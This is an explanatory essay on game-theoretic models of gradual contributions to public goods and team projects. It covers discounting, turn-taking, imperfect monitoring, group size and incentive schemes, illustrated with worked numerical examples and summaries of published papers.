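At δ = 0.75, the jump raises each person's gain from 4.7 to 5.9. This increase is larger than the value of the jump itself, because the jump makes a last gift possible, which allows larger gifts in earlier rounds. The jump can also sustain giving when people would be too impatient to give without it. At δ = 0.45, the three players can still finish the 42-chip project in 12 rounds, with gifts that rise from about 0.6 to 1.9, but each gains only about 0.6 out of a possible 8.

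Adding people lowers the critical discount factor if each chip still brings every member half a chip. It falls from 0.5 with three people to 0.25 with five, because more people can withhold their gifts from a defector. If the group instead divides the same total return of 1.5 among more members, the critical discount factor rises to about 0.63 with ten people and approaches two thirds in very large groups. At δ = 0.9, a group of ten would then reach 81% of the possible gain, compared with 89% for three.

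### Shorter rounds

A person who withholds a gift gains immediately and loses the others' gifts one round later. The threat of this loss therefore works better if people are more patient or the rounds are shorter. Both changes raise the discount factor per round, which is the only quantity the formulas depend on.

If Ana, Ben and Cal value a chip a year from now at 0.75 of a chip today, the time between rounds makes a large difference to the project without a jump.

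| Time between rounds | Discount factor per round | Share of possible gain | Time until the account is 99% full |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 0.75 | 67% | 11 years |
| One month | 0.976 | 98% | 6 months |
| One week | 0.994 | 99.4% | 6 weeks |
| One day | 0.9992 | 99.9% | 6 days |

The account is 99% full after seven rounds, whether rounds are monthly, weekly or daily. People still have to give in steps, but the steps can be quick. Marx and Matthews found that in some of their equilibria the time to completion shrinks to zero as rounds get shorter. Matthews (2008), in *Achievable Outcomes in Smooth Dynamic Contribution Games*, proves a similar result for projects in which each addition to the stock is worth a little less than the one before. Once rounds are short enough, the same sequence of gifts can remain an equilibrium as they get even shorter, so the group can come close to its final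 total in a "twinkling of the eye".

For a fund drive, this suggests publishing the total more often so donors can respond to a shortfall sooner. The benefit depends on how they respond, though. Ana and Ben can see the garden at every moment and adjust their work immediately, but they still free ride because each makes up part of any shortfall.

Matthews points out that a lower interest rate, unlike a shorter round, also makes a lasting project more valuable. Suppose that a chip buys something that yields each person 0.05 chips a year forever. At an interest rate of 10%, that stream is worth half a chip to each person, which is the private return in the example. At 5% it is worth a whole chip, so Ana would break even by giving alone, and at any lower rate she would gain. The free-rider problem would then disappear without any threats. Shortening the rounds leaves the private return at 0.5,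 so any improvement comes from the threat alone.

### Taking turns

An earlier version of Marx and Matthews's paper reported that some equilibria in which the project is eventually completed, or comes ever closer to completion, are Markov perfect. This holds even though players who respond only to the total contributed so far cannot single out whoever held back.

A contribution-goal equilibrium avoids the difficulty by assigning each part of the project to one person in advance. Ana has to bring the account up to a first goal, Ben then brings it to a second, and Cal to a third, after which it is Ana's turn again. The account total determines whose turn it is, so if Ana gives too little, it is still her turn. The others wait and do not punish her. Matthews describes equilibria of this kind for two people, including one with an infinite sequence of goals.

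Each step has to be exactly the right size. If Ana's step is so large that she would lose from the whole arrangement, she will wait forever. If the steps are small enough for Ben to gain from his turn, he will give his chips at the same time as Ana, bringing everything forward by one round. Both problems disappear only when the person whose turn it is gains exactly nothing from that point on.

Suppose that each step is a fixed fraction of the one before, and let z be that fraction times δ. The person whose turn it is pays for that step and every third step afterwards, and gets λ from every step. The two sides balance when

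λ(1 + z + z²) = 1.

With λ = 0.5 this becomes z² + z = 1, so z is about 0.618. At δ = 0.75, each step is 0.618/0.75 = 0.824 times the one before, and the first goal is 1 − 0.824 = 0.176 of the total, or about 18%. Ana gives 7.4 chips, Ben 6.1, Cal 5.0 and then Ana 4.1. At δ = 0.9, the first goal would be 31% of the total.

Taking turns requires more patience than giving together, since δ has to exceed 0.618 instead of 0.5. At δ = 0.75 it achieves 46% of the possible gain, compared with 67% for giving together. When people give together, two others reward Ana for her gift in the next round, but when they take turns only one does. With only two people this difference disappears, and both methods give the same total gain.

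The gains are also very uneven. At δ = 0.75, Ana gains nothing, Ben gains 3.7 and Cal gains 6.0. As δ approaches 1, the total becomes nearly efficient, with Ben's gain approaching 8.0 and Cal's 13.0, but Ana's stays at zero. She is always indifferent between giving and waiting, so if she lapses she loses nothing but delays the other two by a round. A group that relied on goals would need someone willing to give first without gaining from it.

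### How unequal the shares can be

A group that gives together can also share the cost unequally. For two people without a jump, Lockwood and Thomas show that moderately unequal plans give the pair the same total gain as the best equal plan. With λ = 0.6 and δ = 0.9, one person can pay up to about 57% of the chips without reducing the pair's combined gain. At that limit the two take turns, and the one who goes first gains nothing.

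When benefits level off smoothly and rounds are very short, Matthews finds that a group can come close to an efficient outcome only if that outcome is in the core, which means that no subgroup could do better by paying for a smaller project of its own. If contributing is also never worthwhile for one person alone, the group can come close to every outcome in the core. In Matthews's three-person example, where the efficient stock is 0.73, the core requires each person to pay between about 8% and 58% of the total. These limits on shares are the same whether people all give at once or one after another, provided that everyone keeps getting a turn.

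### What the result requires

Marx and Matthews list three conditions for equilibria that essentially complete the project. People must have similar preferences, because otherwise the threat to stop contributing may not be believable. The horizon must be long, and either people must be patient or the rounds must be short.

The horizon has to be long because each additional round allows only a limited increase in the total. A 42-chip drive that lasts two rounds raises nothing. With any discounting, three rounds are not enough either, because the limits add up to slightly less than 14 chips per player. At δ = 0.75, a jump of one hundredth of a chip would be enough to finish the project, but only over 15 rounds.

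A drive with a deadline and no jump cannot work if people respond to every gain, however small. In *Split it up to Create Incentives*, Martin and Schlag show that splitting a contribution into a sequence of separate payments can solve this problem if selfish people ignore very small gains. Ignoring small gains takes the place of the jump. If Ana holds back only when she would gain more than 0.1 chips by doing so, she will make a last gift of up to 0.2 chips, which makes larger earlier gifts possible.

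Players can lose much of the possible gain even when their discount factor is above the critical level. At δ = 0.55, the three players are patient enough to give without a jump, yet they get only about 18% of the possible gain because they give so little at first. Guéron (2015), in *Failure of gradualism under imperfect monitoring*, also finds that gradual giving can break down when players cannot observe total contributions perfectly.

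Even when all these conditions hold, giving nothing remains an equilibrium at every discount factor below 1 and for every length of round. More patience improves the best outcome but does not rule out the worst. Lockwood and Thomas show that any gift plan that is an equilibrium at one discount factor is also an equilibrium at a higher one, so plans in which giving stops early remain equilibria as players become more patient. At δ = 0.99, an equilibrium of the 42-chip project can give the three players 99% of the possible gain, none of it, or many amounts in between.

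## Where does gradual giving still fall short?

The near-efficient equilibria of Marx and Matthews assume that everyone can give in the same round, that each unit contributed is worth as much as the one before, that everyone sees the exact total, and that people know how much the others value the project. If any of these assumptions fails, the group can lose some or all of the gain.

### Waiting for the other's turn

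Nearly a decade before Marx and Matthews, Admati and Perry (1991), in *Joint Projects without Commitment*, studied two partners who take turns contributing to a project until it is complete and can't take their contributions back. Admati and Perry found a single equilibrium path, on which the partners may never complete a project even if it is worth more to them than it costs.

Suppose Ana and Ben want a footbridge that is worth 12 to each of them once it is finished and nothing before. It costs 20, so together they would gain 4 by building it. They take turns contributing, with a discount factor of δ = 0.9 per turn. The marginal cost of contributing rises very slightly with the amount a person gives at once.

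If it is Ana's turn and g remains to be given, she can make the last gift and get 12 − g. If she passes, Ben will finish on his turn, and she gets 0.9 × 12 = 10.8 without giving any more. She therefore finishes only if g is at most 1.2, or in general (1 − δ)V, where V is the value of the finished project to one person.

When a little more than 1.2 remains, Ana can give the excess, h, and leave the last 1.2 to Ben, which is worth 10.8 − h to her. If she passes, Ben gives h and she has to finish two turns from now, which is worth 0.81 × (12 − 1.2) = 8.75 to her today. So she will give at most 2.05, or δ(1 − δ²)V. The same comparison one step earlier gives a limit of 1.66, and each limit before that is δ² times the one after it, because the giver has to wait two more turns for the same reward.

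These limits have a simple sum:

(1 − δ)V + δ(1 − δ²)V × (1 + δ² + δ⁴ + …) = V.

Ana and Ben can therefore raise no more than 12, which is the most either would pay to build the bridge alone. Neither will start a bridge that costs 20. They will build a bridge that costs 11, but it takes them 13 turns, even though either could build it in one turn and come out ahead. More patience does not change the total, since it makes each gift smaller and the number of gifts larger. When marginal cost rises more steeply, the limits apply to what each gift costs its giver, so the gifts along the path still cost the two of them no more than V in total.

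Admati and Perry contrast this with a "subscription game", which has an efficient outcome. In that game, people make pledges and pay only if the pledges cover the whole cost. Ana pays nothing if the project fails, so she can promise a large share without first paying for part of the bridge and relying on Ben to help finish it.

Marx and Matthews replied that the pessimistic result depends on assuming that players must take turns, that the game never ends and that marginal cost strictly rises. If any one of these assumptions is changed, the 20-unit bridge can be built.

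If Ana and Ben can give at the same time, each giving 10 is an equilibrium. If Ana holds back and Ben expects her to make up the difference, she gets 2 a round later, which is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 now, instead of getting 2 now.

A deadline also works. If Ben has the last turn, he cannot wait for Ana, so he will pay up to 12 to finish. Ana knows this, so she pays 8 on the turn before and gains 10.8 − 8 = 2.8.

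If each unit costs the same, Ben can pay the first 8 while Ana pays the last 12, because Ana gets zero whether she pays all 12 or pays 10.8 and leaves him 1.2. But if marginal cost rises at all, splitting the work is strictly cheaper for her, and the arrangement no longer holds. Iaryczower, Oliveros and Parihar (2026), in *Collaboration between and within groups*, note that with constant unit costs Admati and Perry's gradual equilibrium survives, but a second equilibrium completes the project in one step.

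Alternation is also less damaging when each contribution is useful before the project is complete. The contribution-goal equilibria, in which Ana, Ben and Cal took turns, were nearly efficient when people were very patient.

### Benefits that level off

In the 42-chip project, every chip returned half a chip to each person until the project was complete. Suppose instead that the first chip returns 0.75 of a chip to each of the three people, and each later chip returns 1/120 less than the one before. The group should stop at 50 chips, when the next chip would return only a third of a chip to each person. Since every chip returns less than one chip to its giver, nobody would give alone.

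The rule for the largest gifts is the same as before. Each person's next gift has to be at least

(1 − λ)/(δ(n − 1)λ)

times the current one, where λ is now the private return at the current total. With a constant return this ratio never changes, but with a falling return it rises as the stock grows. At δ = 0.75 it is about 0.22 when the account is empty and reaches 1 at 42 chips. Beyond that, each gift would need the promise of a larger one to follow, and the promises would soon exceed anything the group could want. Giving must therefore die out by the point where

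λ = 1/(1 + δ(n − 1)),

whereas efficiency requires λ = 1/n. The two conditions agree only if δ = 1.

Lockwood and Thomas proved that, for two people with smooth benefits, contributions on the best symmetric equilibrium path approach a level strictly below the efficient one at every discount factor below 1. When the account is close to the efficient total of 50 chips, one more chip from everybody brings each person almost no net gain, but a person who keeps a chip still saves two thirds of a chip. Future cooperation is then worth too little to stop people from keeping their chips.

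| Discount factor | Total the group approaches | Share of the possible gain lost by stopping there |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30 | 16% |
| 0.75 | 42 | 2.6% |
| 0.9 | 47.1 | 0.3% |
| 0.99 | 49.7 | less than 0.01% |

The shortfall exists at every discount factor, but it reduces the group's gain only a little once people are moderately patient, because the missing chips are the least valuable ones. Delay reduces the gain more. At δ = 0.75, the best equal plan starts with gifts of about 5.8 chips each and gives the group about 78% of the possible gain, with roughly nine tenths of the loss coming from waiting.

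Lockwood and Thomas apply the result to two firms in a shrinking market. Each can scrap capacity but cannot rebuild it, and both would earn more if both scrapped. In their example the firms end up with 4/(3 + δ) times the capacity that would maximise their joint profit. The excess is 2.6% at δ = 0.9 and 14% at δ = 0.5.

They also give a case in which patience never helps. Suppose two countries are disarming, and each benefits only from what the other destroys, with a large extra benefit when the other's last weapon is gone. Neither will destroy its last weapon, because the other would have nothing left to offer in return, so neither gets the extra benefit. In the Marx and Matthews model, the person who makes the last gift also gets the extra benefit, but here a country gains nothing from destroying its own last weapon.

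Players can sometimes cooperate more when they are able to backslide a little. Lockwood and Thomas let each player cut their cooperation by a small fixed percentage in every period. A defector can then gain more by cutting back as well as failing to increase, but the other player can also respond by cutting back period after period. For small cuts, the stronger response outweighs the defector's extra gain, so the pair can cooperate more and reach a higher final level. When returns are constant up to a kink, as in the 42-chip project, this is true for cuts of any size.

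### Which totals a group can reach

Lockwood and Thomas looked for the best plan in which two identical people contribute the same amounts. In *Smooth Monotone Contribution Games*, Matthews (2006) studies where any equilibrium can end up, for any number of people and any division of the cost. In this model, benefits are smooth, contributions are permanent, and each contribution is worth less to the person who makes it than it costs them.

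The answer uses a relative of the core that Matthews calls the undercore. It is defined over lists of final contributions, one for each person. A subgroup can object to a list if all its members would prefer some smaller set of contributions made by them alone. The undercore contains the lists to which no subgroup can object. Objections are limited to smaller contributions because people in a dynamic game can always stop early without anybody's agreement, whereas a subgroup that wanted to give more than planned would have to coordinate.

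Every equilibrium ends in the undercore, and the group can get close to almost any list in the undercore if the rounds are short enough.

For the three people with the 50-chip optimum, this limits how they can share the cost. Two of them acting alone would want 30 chips, and they can end up paying for the whole project if the final total is 30 or less. If the total approaches 50, the two can pay at most about 46.7, so the third has to pay at least 3.3. No one person can pay more than 27.1, which is what the finished project is worth to each. Within these limits, any total short of 50 is possible, including zero. The theory therefore restricts how the group can share the cost much more than how much the group contributes in total.

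When people discount the future, the efficient path is never an equilibrium because, as in the 42-chip project, giving everything in the first round leaves nobody any later gifts to lose. Spreading the gifts out causes some delay and, with smooth benefits, also leaves the total below 50. Matthews shows that this shortfall in the total occurs in every equilibrium, including those in which people contribute unequal shares or move at different times. As rounds get shorter, both the delay and the shortfall shrink towards zero, as they did in the project without a jump.

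The result that no equilibrium can end outside the undercore holds even if some people would give a little on their own. But Matthews's proof that a group can reach the undercore's lists applies only when nobody would. If Ana would give ten chips whatever happened, Ben and Cal would have less to threaten her with, and she would have less to threaten them with, since they know she will give those ten chips anyway.

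### Totals that nobody can read exactly

All these plans require people to notice small shortfalls. In the 42-chip project without a jump, the gifts shrink by a third each round at δ = 0.75, so by the tenth round each person owes only about an eighth of a chip. Guéron asks what happens if people see each other's contributions with a small error.

Guéron's result applies to a game in which two players choose how much to contribute, on a continuous scale, over infinitely many periods, and can never reduce their contributions. In any single period, each does strictly better by contributing nothing, although both would be better off if both contributed. Without errors, they can cooperate by raising their contributions gradually. Guéron proves that with smooth errors, however small, both players contribute nothing forever. Errors are smooth when a slightly smaller contribution only slightly changes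 the probability of each possible reading of it.

A rough calculation with the 42-chip project suggests why tiny errors can do so much damage. Suppose everyone's reading of the total has a random error that follows a bell curve and is typically about a tenth of a chip. If Ana holds back a small amount e, she saves e/2, and the chance that the reading falls low enough to trigger the others' punishment rises by at most about 4e. The threat can deter her only if the future gifts she might lose are worth at least about 0.5/4, or an eighth of a chip.

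On the gradual plan, future rounds are worth exactly half of the current gift to each person. By the ninth round that is about 0.09 chips, which is too little to keep anyone giving. The eighth round then has no future giving to support it, so nobody gives in that round either, and the plan unravels back to the first round. If the errors are ten times smaller, the unravelling begins in the fourteenth round but still reaches the first.

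Without errors, players can detect a shortfall of a thousandth of a chip as easily as one of ten chips, so the threat of losing even a very small future gain is enough to deter a very small shortfall.

The calculation covers a single plan, while Guéron's theorem rules out every equilibrium with cooperation. The calculation also shows that the theorem relies on contributions being irreversible, which weakens the threat to stop contributing as the project nears completion. The theorem does not apply if completion brings a jump in benefits, because contributing nothing is then not always the better choice.

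People give more than the theorem predicts. In an experiment reported in *Irreversibility and Monitoring in Dynamic Games* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2023), imperfect monitoring made it harder for people to match one another's cooperation and lowered group contributions throughout, but people still gave.

### Partners who differ

Ana and Ben could not build the 20-unit bridge by taking turns because each hoped the other would do the next piece. This deadlock can disappear if they value the bridge differently. In Compte and Jehiel's variant of Admati and Perry's model, which has a constant unit cost, the partner who values the project more contributes as much as it is worth to them, and the other contributes the rest. As Iaryczower and colleagues summarise the result, each partner makes only one large contribution, and very patient partners complete every project that is worth its cost.

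This optimistic result does not extend to groups. Iaryczower and colleagues study a team of two groups, juniors and seniors. The project again pays only on completion. In each period, one randomly chosen person may contribute, and each unit always costs the same. Members of a group are identical, but the groups can differ in size, how much they value the project, and how often their members get a chance to work on it.

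In one example, two juniors and two seniors each get about 12 from the finished project, with juniors valuing it very slightly more. Everyone is equally likely to be picked to contribute, and δ = 0.9. A junior who is picked will finish the project if no more than about 3.7 remains. When the remainder is close to 3.7, seniors contribute nothing because they expect a junior to finish soon. When less remains, seniors move the project forward in small steps, and they finish it only when about 1.5 or less remains.

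Further from completion the roles reverse. The seniors do the 3.0 units before that, the juniors do the 2.1 before those, and the groups keep alternating in ever shorter stretches. Each stretch lowers the project's value at earlier stages, and lowers it more for the group that has to do the work than for the idle group. Far enough back, the idle group has the stronger reason to get the project moving.

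How long each group works at a time depends on its size and on how often its members get a chance to contribute. How much they value the project only affects which group works last. If a group of ten and a group of two are equally likely to have a member picked, the larger group does eight or nine stretches in a row for every one the smaller group does. Members of a large group can hope that another member will contribute next time, so each stretch lowers their value by less.

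The alternating stretches shrink so fast that they add up to a finite total, about 15.5 in the example with two juniors and two seniors. The team will never start a larger project, although any project that costs less than 48 is worthwhile for four people who each gain 12. Iaryczower and colleagues prove that if the groups have more than one member, some worthwhile projects remain unfinished even as people become perfectly patient (δ approaches 1). If each group has a single member, patient partners complete all of them, in line with Compte and Jehiel's result. Patient people in larger groups fail to finish because they hope someone else in their own group will pay.

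A uniform team does worse still. If all four people have the same value, they can complete projects costing up to 12, which is what one person would pay alone and also the limit for Ana and Ben when they take turns. If half the team has a slightly different value from the other half, the limit rises to 15.5. The divided team also finishes sooner, taking eight periods on average to complete a project that costs 10.5, compared with 16 for the uniform team.

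The divided team gains because its seniors never contribute. In the uniform team, a person who passes can expect whichever of the four is picked next to contribute. In the divided team, a junior who passes has to wait until a junior is picked again, which may take a long time. Because passing can cause a longer delay, each junior is willing to do a bigger piece. No work gets done in periods when a senior is picked, but for large projects the bigger pieces more than make up for this.

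Iaryczower and colleagues suggest that a manager could use small rewards to split a uniform team into two halves with slightly different stakes. By their formulas, this helps only modestly in larger teams. If a team of N very patient people is split into two equal groups, the largest project it can fund costs N/(N − 1) times what one person would pay. That is a third more than a uniform team can fund when N is 4 but only a ninth more when N is 10, even though ten people together should be willing to pay ten times as much as one.

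The result also depends on when people can contribute. If opportunities to contribute come in very quick succession, the cycles disappear. If people contribute in a fixed order, or several at once, other equilibria may exist in which the groups do not alternate. A uniform team also cannot just agree to act as if it had two halves. That would be an equilibrium if each unit cost exactly the same, but not if marginal cost rose even slightly. The same is true of the arrangement in which Ben paid the first 8 for the footbridge and Ana the last 12.

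### Partners who are not equally productive

Hübner, Hilbe and colleagues (2025), in *Time-Dependent Strategies in Repeated Asymmetric Public Goods Games*, consider people whose contributions are worth different amounts to the group. The group shares what it produces in each round and starts again from zero, so past contributions affect later rounds only through how people respond to them. The game therefore isolates the question of whether unequal partners lose anything by giving the same amount in every round.

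In one example, each unit Ana gives becomes 1.5 units and each unit Ben gives becomes 1.1. They split the result equally, so neither would give without the other. The pair gains the most per unit given when Ana gives as large a share as possible, but she will stop giving if her share is too large. With constant gifts and δ = 0.9, the best they can do is for Ana to give 10 and Ben about 5.05 in every round, which yields a net gain of about 0.366 per unit given.

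They can do better if Ben gives nothing in the first round and Ana gives her 10 alone. She is willing to do this because her profit from the later rounds just offsets her loss in the first. The net gain per unit rises to 0.375, the most that any equilibrium allows, but Ben gets all of it.

Hübner and colleagues show that varying the gifts always raises the gain per unit when one person is more productive than all the others, and never does when everybody is equally productive. But if people receive a fixed income in each round and cannot save it, constant gifts always achieve the largest total gain possible in equilibrium, because income that someone doesn't contribute in one round can't be contributed later. Varying the gifts can raise the total gain only when people can save their income.

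The increase from 0.366 to 0.375 is small. Most of this group's loss arises because Ben can never be as productive as Ana. More generally, the burden of better timing falls on whoever goes first. Both here, where Ana goes first, and in a contribution-goal equilibrium, the plan works best when taking part is barely worthwhile for that person.

### Costs that only their owners know

In the models so far, everyone knows what the others stand to gain. Battaglini and Palfrey drop this assumption in a model of protests, strikes and international agreements. Each of n people can join, joining is permanent, and the group succeeds once a required number have joined. Each person knows their own cost of joining but not anyone else's.

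If one volunteer is enough, free riding causes the usual delay but no further harm. People with low costs volunteer early, and as time passes without a volunteer, people with higher and higher costs step forward. Somebody eventually volunteers as long as at least one person's cost is below the value of success, and larger groups get a volunteer sooner.

A group that needs several contributors may end up with too few. After each period in which nobody joins, people raise their estimates of the remaining members' costs. They may eventually become so pessimistic that nobody else joins, even if enough members would have found success worth their cost.

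In very large groups, either success or failure becomes almost certain, depending on what share of the group has to join and how fast this share falls as the group grows. Suppose success is worth $50 to each person, costs are spread evenly between $0 and $100, and 1% of the group has to join. To reach 1%, everyone whose cost is at most $1 must take part.

In a group of 10,000, that means 100 people. A person with a cost of $1 makes a difference only if exactly 99 others join. The chance of that is about 4%, and a 4% chance of $50 is worth $2, so the person joins. In a group of a million, 10,000 people have to join. The chance that exactly 9,999 others do so is about 0.4%, which is worth 20 cents, so a person with a cost of $1 doesn't join. On this rough calculation, joining stops being worthwhile for that person when the group reaches about 40,000 members. Yet in the group of a million, the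 project would cost the 10,000 people with the lowest costs about $5,000 in total and bring all members together $50 million.

The same comparison gives the general condition. If α is the required share, the highest cost that somebody has to bear is proportional to α, and the chance of making a difference is proportional to 1/√(αn). For the two to shrink at the same rate as n grows, α³ has to be proportional to 1/n, so α has to shrink in proportion to the cube root of 1/n.

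Battaglini and Palfrey prove that if the share of members a group needs shrinks faster than one over the cube root of the group's size, there is an equilibrium in which a very large group succeeds almost surely and almost at once. If the share shrinks more slowly, everyone's expected gain goes to zero in every equilibrium. So when a group becomes a thousand times larger, the number of people it needs must grow by less than a factor of a hundred. A group that needs a fixed share of its members, however small, eventually fails as it grows. Even when the share falls fast enough, the theorem guarantees only that a successful equilibrium exists, and the group could still settle on a worse one.

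Patience and repeated rounds cannot rescue a group whose required share shrinks too slowly. To prove this, Battaglini and Palfrey show that whatever people can achieve by waiting and watching, a coordinator could also achieve in one step by asking everyone for their cost and then telling each person whether to join. People would have to find it worthwhile to answer honestly and follow the instructions. Even the best such coordinator can secure only a vanishing gain for this group.

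## When does effort rise instead of fall?

Effort tends to rise when a project pays only on completion, because people have more reason to work as the reward gets closer. Kessing (2007), in *Strategic Complementarity in the Dynamic Private Provision of a Discrete Public Good*, showed that contributions to an all-or-nothing public good are complements across time. Contributions to a good that can come in any amount, like Ana and Ben's garden, are substitutes.

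### A prize at the end

Suppose Ana and Ben are writing a dictionary that takes 30 units of work. When it is finished, a publisher will pay them 40, which they will split equally. They get nothing for an unfinished dictionary. As in the garden, effort u costs u²/2 a year and both discount the future at 10% a year, but finished entries don't wear out.

Let J be what the project is worth to Ana at some stage, after subtracting the cost of the work she still has to do. One more finished unit raises J by some amount p, and she works up to the point where u = p. A year's interest on J has to equal what the year brings her. She and Ben together finish 2u units, each worth p = u to her, and her own effort costs u²/2, so

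0.1J = 2u² − u²/2 = 1.5u².

When they write the last entry, J is 20, so effort u is 1.15. We can find effort at earlier stages by comparing two stages one unit apart. The left side of the equation differs by about 0.1u and the right side by 3u times the difference in effort, so effort rises by 0.1/3, or 1/30, with each finished unit. With all 30 units still to write, each writer's effort is only 0.15.

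A planner would use S, the value of the project to both of them, and the same reasoning gives 0.1S = u². S is 40 at completion, so efficient effort ends at 2.00. It starts at 0.50 and rises by 1/20 with each finished unit.

| | Equilibrium | Efficient plan |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's effort at the start | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| Each person's effort at completion | 1.15 | 2.00 |
| Time to completion | 30 years | 14 years |
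| Each person's payoff, valued at the start | 0.36 | 1.25 |
| Largest project the pair would undertake | 34.6 | 40 |

These figures follow from general formulas in *Project design with limited commitment and teams* (Georgiadis, Lippman and Tang, 2014). Equilibrium effort rises more than sevenfold while efficient effort only quadruples, yet the pair get less than a third of the possible gain in equilibrium. When half the dictionary is done, each of them works about 0.65, while the efficient level is 1.25. Whether effort rises or falls is therefore a poor guide to how much free riding costs the pair.

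Some worthwhile dictionaries never get started. If r is the interest rate and V is each person's prize, n people will undertake a project in equilibrium only if it is smaller than

√(2V(2n − 1)/r),

while the efficient limit is n√(2V/r). For two people, the projects between 34.6 and 40 units that they abandon would have earned them very little. The loss is much larger in bigger groups if each member still gets 20. Ten people would give up on any project above about 87 units, although projects of up to 200 are worth doing. A project of 100 units would bring each of them a gain of 5, and none of them would write a word.

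Even the 30-unit dictionary may never get started. Someone working alone for a prize of 20 would do at most 20 units, so, as in the chip game, it is also an equilibrium for nobody to contribute. Georgiadis and Powell point out that this second equilibrium exists whenever a project is too large for one person but small enough for the group.

Effort rises only if people discount the future, because otherwise a closer prize is worth no more to them than a distant one. If the interest rate were 5% instead of 10%, the pair would get 68% of the possible gain instead of 29%, and effort would rise by only 1/60 with each unit.

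### What the complementarity does

Ben does more when the dictionary is further along, and expecting this encourages Ana to work, unlike in the garden. On the efficient path, effort grows by 10% a year, the same as the interest rate. In equilibrium it grows by only 6.7% a year, because each does some extra work early on to get the other to do more.

This distortion causes only a small loss in the example. Each person's effort has a present cost of 0.62, compared with a minimum of 0.58 for finishing on the same date. Most of the loss comes from finishing 16 years late, which happens because each writer counts only half of the publisher's payment.

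Some projects, like the railway, also produce benefits before they are finished. *Projects and Team Dynamics* (Georgiadis 2014) models the case where these benefits grow as the project advances. Effort can then rise at first and fall later, because people who already enjoy most of the benefits have less to gain from finishing. The paper's numerical examples show this pattern when the early benefits are large relative to the prize.

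He also considers projects that advance at random and are cancelled if setbacks push them back too far. People then work both to finish and to avoid cancellation. Effort can be high near the cancellation point, lower in the middle and high again near completion. If the cancellation point is close enough, effort falls all the way to completion, even though the project pays only then.

### Larger teams

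Georgiadis's main result is that members of a larger team work harder than members of a smaller one while the project is far from completion, and less hard when it is close.

Adding people to a team has two opposing effects on each member's effort. In a team of n, a member who slacks off saves effort now and will later have to make up only 1/n of the lost progress, so the incentive to free ride grows with team size. This effect matters most near the end, when everyone is working hard and slacking off saves a lot of effort. But a larger team also finishes sooner, which makes the prize worth more today and encourages effort. This second effect matters most when there is a long way to go.

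Suppose four people write the dictionary and split the 40 equally. At completion they do 2.14 units a year in total, or 0.53 each, compared with 2.31 in total for Ana and Ben. But when more than 18 units are left, the four do more in total than the pair. They finish the 30-unit dictionary about two years sooner, and each gains 0.39 instead of 0.36, even though each gets half as much money at the end. For a 10-unit dictionary, each of the four would gain 5.4, compared with 10.1 for each of the pair.

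The result for total effort is less general than the one for individual effort. Georgiadis can guarantee that a larger team does less in total near completion only when the members share a fixed prize and the cost of effort is quadratic, as it is here. If the publisher instead paid each author 20 however many there were, four authors would do more in total than two at every stage, though each of the four would work less than each of the two once fewer than 21 units remained. When each member's prize does not depend on team size, adding a member always makes everyone better off.

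A manager with a fixed budget might therefore want to shrink the team as the end approaches. Georgiadis finds that retiring one of two people partway through helps only if the project is short enough, because both work less before the retirement than they would if both were staying to the end. He cautions against applying this too literally, since members of real teams can often monitor one another and reach a better outcome than this equilibrium.

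### A finish line that moves

Rising effort creates a further problem if someone other than the contributors decides when the project is finished. Georgiadis, Lippman and Tang study a manager who keeps part of the project's value, does none of the work and can't commit to its size in advance. Their examples include Steve Jobs, who reportedly kept changing the requirements for the first iPod as work went on.

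Suppose the dictionary is worth 1 for every unit it contains, and the publisher keeps half. At the start the authors work slowly, so an extra unit would mean a long extra wait. Near the end they work fast, so the same unit would add only a short delay. The closer the dictionary is to completion, therefore, the bigger the publisher wants it to be.

By the paper's formulas, a publisher who could commit to a size at the start would ask for 4.9 units, while one who could not commit at all would continue to 6.7. Ana and Ben, who bear the cost of writing, would stop at 3.75 and would not change their minds along the way. When the publisher can't commit, they foresee the extra demands and work less from the beginning. The publisher's profit, valued at the start, is 0.69 with commitment, 0.64 without it, and 0.66 if Ana and Ben choose the size. A publisher who can't make a credible promise therefore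 does better to leave the decision to them.

### Threats and luck

The equilibrium so far assumes that Ana and Ben respond only to how much of the dictionary exists. If progress is perfectly predictable, they can also punish each other for slacking. Georgiadis, Lippman and Tang show that efficient effort is an equilibrium if both plan to work efficiently while the dictionary is on schedule and to switch to the slow equilibrium as soon as it falls behind. Either can detect a shortfall immediately, so neither gains anything significant by slacking.

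This becomes doubtful once luck affects progress. Suppose that luck typically moves the count by one unit in either direction over a year, and that Ana's effort is 0.5 units a year below what she agreed to. After a year the count is half a unit lower on average, and Ben might suspect Ana. After a day it is only about 0.0014 lower, while luck typically moves it by about 0.05. Daily counts let Ben respond sooner, but he can learn almost nothing about Ana's effort from each one, so if he punishes her for low counts, he will mostly be punishing her for bad luck.

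As checks become more frequent, Ana has less to gain from slacking before the next one, but the harm from false alarms grows faster than this gain shrinks. Georgiadis conjectures that, with random progress and unobserved effort, no symmetric equilibrium based on punishment does better than the one in which people respond only to the state of the project. He bases this on Sannikov and Skrzypacz's proof for a similar model but does not prove it for his own. If Ana and the other authors could see each other's effort, threats of punishment would work again.

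In the 42-chip project, by contrast, every missing chip showed up in the total, and reporting the total more often brought the group closer to the efficient outcome.

### Paying each other to work

Cvitanić and Georgiadis offer a remedy that doesn't rely on anyone threatening to stop working. While writing the dictionary, each author pays money into a joint savings account, at a rate that depends only on how much of the dictionary is written. When the dictionary is finished, they divide the account and the publisher's 40.

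The payments should make each author face the planner's problem, which counts the full prize and both people's effort costs. So Ana should receive 40 on completion, and at every stage she should pay the cost of Ben's efficient effort as well as bearing her own. Ben should likewise receive 40 and pay the cost of Ana's efficient effort at every stage.

The publisher's money and the account together couldn't cover two payouts of 40, so each author also gives up a fixed sum of 1.25. Each pays 0.125 a year in interest on it until the dictionary is finished, and then pays the 1.25 itself. The present value of these payments is the same whatever the completion date, so they don't change how hard anyone wants to work.

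Ana's payments start at 0.25 a year and rise to 2.125. By completion the account holds 37.5, which together with the publisher's 40 is exactly enough to pay each author 38.75. Net of payments and effort, each gains 1.25, as on the efficient path.

The full prize makes up for the ignored benefit, and the rising payments remove the motive to rush at the start. If Ana does extra work early, Ben moves on to harder work sooner, but she then has to pay for that harder work. On the efficient path, the last bit of Ben's effort costs what it is worth to the two of them together. Since Ana receives the whole prize and pays all of Ben's cost, getting slightly more work out of him brings her no net gain.

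The scheme has demanding requirements:

- Everyone must be able to see how far the project has progressed, although nobody needs to see anyone's effort.
- Each author needs cash at the start. In the example that is about 4.7, nearly four times what each stands to gain, and the amount rises with the size of the group.
- The authors must be willing to destroy money. If they work too slowly, the account grows larger than planned, and the surplus must go to nobody. Otherwise an author could dawdle, let the account grow and collect more at the end.

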